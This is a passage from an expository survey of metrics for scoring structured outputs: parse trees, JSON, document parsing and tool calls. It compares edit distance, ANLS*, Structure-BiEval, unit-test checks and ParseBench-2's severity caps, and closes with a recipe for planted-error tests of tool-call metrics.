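Linguists have compared trees for much longer. A syntactic parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, usually written in brackets. The standard score, which dates from 1991, counts the phrases in the output that cover exactly the same words as a phrase in the reference answer. Later versions also require the two phrases to have the same label.

Sampson and Babarczy (2003), in *A test of the leaf-ancestor metric for parse accuracy*, give an example in which this is too harsh. "S" marks a clause and "NP" a noun phrase:

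```
Reference: [S it is not [NP a mess [S you can make sense of]]]
Output:    [S it is not [NP a mess [S you can make sense]] of]
```

Only "of" is in the wrong place, but two of the three phrases now end a word early, so bracket counting gives 0.333.

The leaf-ancestor measure, which Sampson had used since the 1980s, compares each word's path to the root in both trees. The path lists the phrases that contain the word, from the smallest to the whole sentence, with markers for where phrases begin and end. To score a word, the measure divides the edit distance between its two paths by their combined length and subtracts the result from 1. The path for "of" shrinks from S, NP, S and an end marker to S and an end marker, so two deletions over a combined length of six give a score of 0.67. "Sense" scores 0.86 because it now ends a phrase, and the other eight words score 1. The average is 0.952.

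Among 500 outputs from one parser, bracket counting ranked this output in the worst tenth, while the leaf-ancestor measure ranked it in the second-best tenth. Sampson and Babarczy argue that their measure agrees better with a linguist's judgement. The example is convincing, but they made the judgements themselves and had an interest in the result. A more practical advantage is that the score for each word shows where the parser went wrong. One drawback is that an error near the root changes the path of every word below it, although a commentator told them that such errors also do more harm in practice.

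*Tree-distance and some other variants of evalb* (Emms, 2008) applied tree edit distance to the same problem. This measure can match two phrases that cover slightly different words, as long as the match preserves word order and nesting. In one example with a misplaced word, bracket counting requires three deletions and three insertions, for a score of 0.25, while tree edit distance requires only one of each, for a score of 0.75. Emms thought even the higher score was arguably too severe, because the word had only moved.

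Bracket counting can also be too lenient. If two phrases cover the same words, it ignores which one is inside the other. In a made-up example from Emms, "not" contains "exists" in one tree, and "exists" contains "not" in the other. Bracket counting gives this pair a perfect score, while the tree edit distance is 2.

The choice of measure made little difference to how parsers ranked. Emms compared six on 2,416 newspaper sentences, and only two swapped places when scored by tree edit distance instead of bracket counting. Those two were less than 0.1 points apart on either measure, and other small changes to the scoring also swapped them. The choice sometimes mattered much more for single sentences. In one, the parser attached "Friday" to a list of companies instead of to the verb, and the result ranked 504 places lower by bracket counting than by tree edit distance.

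*Evaluating Dependency Parsing* (Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, 2011) deals with reference answers that follow different conventions. Some linguists treat "on" as the main word of "on Sunday", and others choose "Sunday". A parser trained on one convention loses marks when scored against the other, even if its analysis is correct.

Tsarfaty and colleagues first convert all the trees to a form that doesn't depend on which word is the main one. They then build a shared reference tree containing only what the conventions agree on, and measure each parser's tree edit distance to it, without counting edits that only reflect the parser's own convention. Bracket counting would penalise a parser for phrases that were right under its own convention but missing from the shared tree.

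They trained the same parser once on each convention:

| Scoring method | Trained on "on" as main word | Trained on "Sunday" as main word |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words attached correctly, "on" reference | 0.879 | 0.598 |
| Tree edit distance, "on" reference | 0.924 | 0.832 |
| Tree edit distance, shared reference | 0.927 | 0.927 |

The first two rows use different scales, so their gaps are not strictly comparable. Even so, changing the distance clearly left a gap that changing the reference removed. Evaluators of JSON may likewise gain more from accepting both "title" and "name" than from using a better tree algorithm.

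### ANLS* and Structure-BiEval

*ANLS\** (Peer, Schöpf and colleagues, 2024) extends the ANLS score from single strings to nested data. It pairs dictionary entries by key and list items by whichever pairing gives the highest total. It scores each pair of strings as ANLS does, with the same cut-off, and divides the total by the number of values, including any that are missing or invented. Every value has the same weight, regardless of its length or depth in the tree.

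The order of lists never counts, so a list with the right commands in the wrong order scores 1. The method also compares numbers as text. Peer and colleagues show that 0.199999999 scores 0 against 0.2, though the two are almost equal. By the same rule, 1000 scores 0.75 against 100.

*Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores structure and content separately. For the structure score, it divides the tree edit distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. For the content score, it turns each value into a triple of its path, its field name and the value itself, then divides the number of triples the two outputs share by the number of distinct triples across both.

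One of their examples shows why this is useful. A row in a table of bank transactions had a balance of 20,590.90, but the model's output split it into two columns at the comma. The balance became 20, and every later value moved one column to the right. The output still scored 0.957 on BLEU, while its content score was 0.566.

Zhao and colleagues tested 15 models by describing data in words and asking for it in a given format. On nested data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.80 for structure and 0.63 for content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models learn the structure of data before its exact content. But part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. If one value out of three is wrong, the two outputs share two of four distinct triples, so the content score falls to 0.5. In the nine-node payment tree, the same error counts as one relabelling, so the structure score would be at least 0.89.

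Like the leaf-ancestor measure, the content score is very sensitive to errors near the root. If a model wraps the whole payment in an extra "data" object, every path changes and the content score is 0, although the tree gains only two nodes.

Scoring structure and content separately also fails to distinguish safe errors from dangerous ones. Zhao and colleagues give 0 on both scores to any output that a standard parser can't read. An output with a missing comma therefore scores worse than one that pays the wrong person, even though the software would reject the malformed output and make the wrong payment.

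### The wrong payee and the wrong memo

The next table applies three of these scores to the payment, with one more change: the memo now reads "home" instead of "rent".

| Change | Character edit similarity | ANLS* | Structure-BiEval content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys reordered | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| City moved | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Ann" instead of "Ana" | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| "home" instead of "rent" | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

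Both newer scores clearly improve on comparing characters, because they ignore the reordered keys and penalise the misplaced city heavily. They also stop long fields from dominating the total, as the browser description could in the log parsers' scores.

But ANLS* still gives a better score to the wrong payee than to the wrong memo, because it compares the text inside each field by edit distance and "Ann" is close to "Ana". The solution is to choose a comparison that suits each field. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on extracting data from documents, does this. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts can differ by a small margin such as 0.1%, and a language model judges whether free text has the same meaning. With these rules, "Ann" would fail as a match for "Ana", 0.199999999 would pass as a match for 0.2, and 1000 would fail as a match for 100.

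Their results also show that checking an output's form is not enough. For one type of document, 90% of the outputs were valid JSON, but only 12.5% of the fields passed.

Even with the right comparison for each field, a wrong payee counts the same as a wrong memo if all fields have equal weight. In larger outputs, a serious error also lowers the score less. The largest form in ExtractBench has 369 fields, so a single wrong field would lower the share of correct fields by only 0.3 percentage points, whether it held a company's total debt or a footnote.

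Chen, Gantt and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View of Evaluation Metrics for Structured Prediction*, describe many scores that multiply the results for a record's fields instead of averaging them. If each field scores 1 or 0, this is the same as strict scoring, because one wrong field gives the whole record a 0. A payment to Ann would fail, but so would a payment to Ana with the wrong memo.

An average over many trees can hide rare errors, just as an average over strings can. He and colleagues report a mean tree score of 0.66 both for building red-black trees and for building k-d trees, two ways of organising data. But 13.3% of the answers in the red-black task had a normalised tree edit distance above 0.5, compared with none in the k-d task. The distribution of distances would still not separate a wrong payee from a wrong memo, because each is one relabelling in a nine-node tree, unless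 the two errors carried different penalties.

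## Can a metric be made to respond to how serious an error is?

A wrong payee is worse than a wrong memo, but comparing an output's text, fields or tree with the reference answer can't show this. Someone has to decide how serious each kind of error is and build that into the metric. Most of the recent attempts to do this come from document parsing, in which a model converts an image of a page into text and tables that software can use.

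### Pass-or-fail checks

One approach replaces edit distance with short pass-or-fail checks. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) use such checks to test olmOCR 2, a document parser, in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR*. They call them unit tests, after the tests programmers write for small pieces of code. A check might require that a certain phrase appears, that a page number doesn't, that one passage comes before another, or that a formula looks right when a program draws it.

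They give two cases in which such checks disagree with edit distance. The first is a floating caption, which a parser can reasonably place before or after the main text. A check that two passages follow each other without interruption accepts either position. Edit distance heavily penalises the position that the reference answer doesn't use, yet it can give partial credit to a caption placed in the middle of the passage.

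The second case is a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language that often has several ways to write the same thing. Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{a}{b}`, which draws a over b:

| Output | What it draws | Normalised edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| `{a \over b}` | a over b | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| `\frac{b}{a}` | b over a | 2/11 = 0.18 |

A check that compares the drawn formulas passes the first output and fails the second.

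Poznanski and colleagues also used the checks to train olmOCR 2. The model made 28 attempts at each page, and the reward for each attempt was the share of checks it passed, so an attempt that passed four of six checks received 0.67. Writing checks by hand takes hours, so they had Claude Sonnet 4 rebuild real pages as web pages, and a program derived the checks from the web pages' code. If Claude misread a word, the check was still correct, because olmOCR 2 was given the rebuilt page to read. This produced 30,381 checks for 2,186 pages, at about $0.12 a page.

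The parser's score on the team's own benchmark rose from 78.5 to 82.4, with the largest gain in tables. But this step also added new training pages and averaged six trained models, and the benchmark uses the same kind of checks as the reward. So the result doesn't show that checks train a better parser than edit distance would.

Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *ParseBench-2* that a pass rate gives every failed check equal weight. An attempt that fails two of six checks gets 0.67 whether it left in two page numbers or got two totals wrong. The checks can also miss errors, because the training set had about 14 checks per page and a financial table can have hundreds of numbers.

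Other researchers have tried to fix edit distance instead. *SCORE* (Li, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ordinary edit similarity and a second score that tolerates rearranged tables, then takes the higher. This raises the score of a parser that lists a table by column instead of by row. But taking the higher score can only raise a result, so a wrong digit in a long page still barely lowers the score.

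### Weighted edits and weighted errors

The standard recurrence adds 1 to the distance for every edit, but an evaluator can give edits to some fields more weight than edits to others. If a wrong payee adds 50 and a wrong memo adds 1, the payment to Ann is 50 times as far from the reference answer as the payment with the wrong memo, although the unweighted tree edit distance is 1 for both.

Translation researchers use a similar idea without counting edits. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts mark each error in a translation and rate its severity. The score is a count of the errors, weighted by severity. If a major error counts 5 and a minor one counts 1, a translation with one major and three minor errors gets 8 penalty points, however many characters the errors cover. The drawback is that experts have to read every output.

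Fang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCopilot*, give the job to a language model. They wanted to measure how much work a writer has to do to fix a suggested sentence. The model lists the changes that would turn the suggestion into the reference text and gives each one a cost:

| Part of the change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Adding or changing a complex item, such as a name, a technical term or a precise number | 3 |
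| Adding or changing a simple item, such as a common noun | 1 |
| Rewording what connects the items | 0 to 2 |

In one of their examples, a suggestion gives the temperature of an experiment as 273 K instead of 298 K. Levenshtein distance counts two substitutions, as it would for two typos. The weighted distance treats the temperature as a complex item, because the writer may have to look it up.

Fang and colleagues compared the scores with the time people spent editing a language model's suggestions. The weighted distance had a correlation of 0.69 with editing time, a real but modest improvement over 0.59 for Levenshtein distance. The weights also depend on the model's judgement, and even the worked example in its instructions wrongly adds a point for changing "protein" to "The protein", when both sentences already begin with "The protein".

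Editing time is also a poor measure of harm. An error that nobody notices takes no time to fix, but it may be the one that causes harm. Under these rules, a missing "not" would probably count as a small change of wording and add a penalty of 1 or 2, less than the penalty for a misspelt surname. Paying 1,000 instead of 100 would add a penalty of 3, the same as paying 101.

### Target score drops

ParseBench-2, released in November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far to make a metric reflect how serious an error is. Its developers work for LlamaIndex, which sells a document parser. They argue that people can often say how bad an error is more easily than they can write a formula for it, so they first decided how much each kind of error should lower the score, then adjusted the metrics until the scores matched those decisions.

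| Severity | Meaning | Example | Required drop, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Can mislead a reader | "not" is missing from a sentence | At least 10 |
| Major | Leaves a visible gap | A form field has lost its value | At least 5 |
| Minor | Keeps the meaning | A spelling mistake | 1 to 25 |
| Benign | Gives the same information in another form | A table is in HTML instead of Markdown | 0 |

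To test a metric, Doulcet and colleagues take a correct output, add one error, such as changing $4,200 to $4,700 on a form, and see how far the score falls. If it falls by less than 10 points, the metric fails the test. They also make harmless changes, such as rewriting the form as a two-column table. These should leave the score unchanged, though they allow a drop of less than half a point.

They wrote 330 such changes for six kinds of content: text, formatting, tables, charts, forms, and the position of each item on the page. Of these, 87 are critical, 71 major, 58 minor and 90 benign. They did not grade the other 24 because the severity of those changes depends too much on how people will use the document.

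A coding agent then looked for tests that a metric failed and proposed changes to its code. The researchers kept a change if it brought the score drops closer to the targets, broke no test that the metric had already passed, and didn't seem tailored to a single test. In one round, they found that inserting a decimal point into a number in a table, which turns 35 into 3.5, lowered the score too little because the metric treated some numbers as labels that the parser had reworded. After they fixed this, the share of tables whose scores dropped enough rose from 56% to 98%.

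### The severity cap

The final score for a page is the lower of two numbers. One is a content score, which measures how much of the page the parser recovered. The other is a severity cap, which depends only on the errors that the metric detects:

```
cap   = 1 - 0.10 × critical errors
          - 0.05 × major errors
          - 0.01 × minor errors (at most 0.15 in total)

score = the lower of the content score and the cap
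```

The cap can't fall below 0. The metric for item positions has no cap.

A single critical error therefore limits a page to 90 points, however long the page is. In text, each further critical error counts in full on a page of up to 400 tokens, but only a third as much on a page of 1,200. Five wrong numbers lower the cap to 50 on a page of 300 tokens and to 76.7 on a page of 1,200.

Doulcet and colleagues give examples of how older metrics score errors. On one page, moving a sidebar lowered edit similarity to 63.8, while deleting it lowered the score only to 81.9, so a parser would have scored higher by losing the text than by putting it in the wrong order. In their previous benchmark, a table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers still scored 98.7. If no column had more than two of those errors, the new cap would be about 74.

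### Results of the planted-error tests

The researchers summarise how well a metric follows their policy in one number:

```
compliance = 100 × (1 - 0.5 × share of critical tests failed
                      - 0.3 × share of major tests failed
                      - 0.2 × share of minor tests failed
                      - share of benign tests failed)
```

A perfect metric gets 100. A metric that gives every output the same score gets 0, because it fails every test with an error and passes every benign one. A metric that takes off 15 points for any difference also gets 0. Exact match gets −20 if it rejects all the benign changes, because it also takes off too much for a typing error (100 points).

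For everything except item positions, they made each change to correct outputs for 100 real pages wherever it applied. This gave 16,059 tests.

| Content | Content score only | Cap only | Lower of the two | Best outside metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 29.5 |
| Formatting | 40.7 | 86.5 | 86.6 | −4.7 |
| Tables | 50.0 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 58.2 |
| Charts | 46.4 | 83.3 | 86.1 | 30.6 |
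| Forms | 20.4 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 37.4 |

The best outside metric for text, at 29.5, is a form of edit similarity from OmniDocBench, a popular benchmark. It matches up blocks of text before comparing them. Simpler versions do much worse. In a small trial on two pages, the OmniDocBench version scored 32 and an ordinary character comparison scored −49. The ordinary comparison must have penalised at least 49% of the benign changes, because a metric that failed every test containing an error would still score 0 if it penalised no benign changes.

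The cap accounts for nearly all of the metric's performance. On text, it gets 88.3 by itself, and adding the content score, which measures similarity, raises this by only 0.2. The cap is a weighted count of errors, much like MQM with software in place of the experts. The most useful part of ParseBench-2 for following a severity policy is therefore its set of error detectors.

### A model as the judge

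A language model might be able to judge errors directly. Doulcet and colleagues tested this by showing Claude Haiku 5.5 a page and two outputs and asking it to pick the better output or call a tie. It usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one. But when both outputs had errors, it picked the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. When two outputs differed only in harmless ways, it often picked one instead of calling a tie.

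This is a weak result for the judge, though the test put it at some disadvantage. The researchers told it to assess how faithfully each output preserved the page but didn't give it the severity policy, so it had to infer which errors they considered serious. They tried only one model and one set of instructions, and collected one judgement per comparison. A stronger model given the policy might do much better.

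*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which measures the severity of factual errors in models' answers, gives its judges far more guidance. They use a nine-level scale from 0 to 4, with three worked examples for each level. Two models score each answer, and no model scores its own. If the two scores are within one point, the final score is their average. Otherwise a third model also scores the answer, and the final score is the median. But even a detailed scale suits only some uses. This one treats a wrong middle name as a minor error, which is fair for a history question, but the same error could be serious in a bank transfer.

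### Weaknesses of ParseBench-2

Doulcet and colleagues say that the severity levels are their own judgement, and some of their choices are debatable. They rate it a major error when a parser returns a form with every value missing, but a critical error when it misreads a single digit, because a reader can see that a blank form is blank. That reasoning is sensible for a human reader, but a program might treat the blanks as zeros.

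The policy isn't entirely consistent either. The introduction suggests that writing 1,250 as 1250 should carry no penalty, and the rules for forms match this. But the rules for text and tables classify a missing separator as a minor error and require a deduction of at least one point.

A more serious problem is that the targets don't require a metric to penalise critical errors more than minor ones. A metric that took off 25 points for a spelling mistake and 10 for a missing "not" would meet both targets. The real metrics are better than that, but many minor errors together can still lower a score more than one critical error. A page with 15 spelling mistakes can score at most 85, while a long page with one wrong amount can score 90, even though an accountant would probably prefer the page with the spelling mistakes.

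The comparison with other metrics is also uneven. The researchers tuned their own metrics on these test scenarios, but nobody tuned the older ones, so the 88.5 partly measures how well the tuning worked. It doesn't show how the metric would respond to errors the researchers hadn't thought of, or to a policy written by somebody else. A fairer test would use kinds of error that neither the researchers nor the coding agent had seen during development.

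We also don't know whether the scores predict harm. The researchers haven't yet tested whether a parser with a higher score leads to fewer wrong answers or bad decisions when other software uses its output.

The company's own product, LlamaParse, also comes first. Its best version scores 90.1 overall, compared with 85.7 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best general-purpose model. Other versions of LlamaParse come second and fourth. Most of the lead over Claude comes from charts, where LlamaParse scores 92.6 and Claude scores 74.1. Without charts, the gap shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.5, and Claude does better on text. The company chose the pages, the policy and the weights, and different reasonable choices could have produced a different winner, though this doesn't mean that it rigged the benchmark.

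Users can change some of these choices because the benchmark records the errors it detects separately from the penalties. A hospital could deduct 50 points for a wrong unit and recalculate every score without rerunning the parsers.

### A cap for the tenfold payment

The same method works for tool calls, but the penalties need to be larger. The call that pays 1,000 instead of 100 has an edit similarity of 0.96, and the correct call with three extra spaces has 0.90. If an evaluator uses edit similarity as the content score and copies the penalty of 0.10 for a critical error, the overpayment scores 0.90, the same as the correct call with extra spaces.

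A penalty of 0.10 may suit a long report, because one wrong number leaves most of the page useful. A payment of ten times the right amount has much less to recommend it. With a hypothetical penalty of 0.90 for a wrong amount, the cap is 0.10:

| Call | Content score | Cap | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 1,000 instead of 100 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Pays 100, with three extra spaces | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

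The calls are now ranked correctly, but the harmless call still loses 0.10 for its spaces. A cap can only lower a score, so it can't correct a content score that is too low. The evaluator also has to parse both calls as JSON and compare the values, which gives the second call a content score of 1.

Averaging then hides most of the improvement. System A from the section on averages overpays on ten of 10,000 calls. Its mean score would be 0.9991, less than a thousandth below the score of a system that never overpays.

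### Testing a tool-call metric

Anyone with a set of correct tool calls can run a planted-error test on the metric they already use. It takes five steps:

1. List the errors that could occur and decide how serious each one is for the people who will use the system. The types that Xu and colleagues count are a good start: missing tools, wrong times, missing arguments, other wrong values and calls that nobody wanted. Past incidents are another good source.
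2. Write down how far the score should fall for each severity level before looking at any scores. Make sure that the smallest drop for a critical error is larger than the largest drop for a minor one.
3. Plant one error at a time in many different calls, and make some harmless changes too. Run the changed calls in a sandbox to confirm that the harmful ones do harm and the harmless ones don't.
4. Score each call before and after the change, and report the share of tests that meet the target separately for each type of error.
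5. If the metric needs changes, tune it on some types of error and test it on others, preferably ones that another person wrote.

This small example uses the call that pays Ana 100 euros, from the section on tool calls. The three metrics are edit similarity, the share of reference arguments that are right, and a strict rule that passes an output if it makes every required call with the right arguments. The targets are from ParseBench-2.

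| Planted change | Severity | Target drop | Edit similarity | Share of arguments | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ann" instead of "ana" | Critical | At least 10 | 0.9 | 20 | 100 |
| Extra call that closes the account | Critical | At least 10 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Last brace missing | Major | At least 5 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Space after every colon and comma | Benign | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |

Edit similarity misses three of the four targets. The other two metrics miss only the extra call, a gap that came up earlier with strict scoring. Four changes to a single call, worked out by hand in a few minutes, were enough to expose these misses.

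The test is especially useful when the metric relies on a model. Karumuri and colleagues instruct their judge to also give zero marks for values, types and formats when a required argument is missing. Because this is only an instruction, the judge may not always follow it. Deleting a required argument from 100 correct calls would show how often it does. Even if the judge followed the instruction in all 100, by the rule of three it might still fail to apply it in up to about 3% of similar cases.

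### Errors that nobody listed

A planted-error test can cover only errors that somebody thought to plant. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) describes this as a closed-world assumption. Checks and model judges find the kinds of failure their designers had in mind, whereas edit distance has the advantage of counting every difference from the reference answer. In the table above, it was the only metric whose score changed because of the extra call, and any other addition would have changed it too.

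An evaluator can score outputs with the error detectors and use edit distance to find those that differ from the reference answer even though no detector found an error. The evaluator then reads a sample of these outputs. If most differ only in spacing, a program can remove the spacing before computing edit distance, which leaves far fewer outputs to review. The evaluator adds any new kind of error to the list of errors to check for in the next test.

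Planting one error at a time also reveals little about how errors combine. If an output changes a payment from 100 to 10,000 and the currency unit from euros to cents, either change alone would be critical, but together they leave the amount correct. Errors could also look harmless when tested separately but be harmful together. For example, an agent might raise a spending limit in one call and make a large payment in the next.
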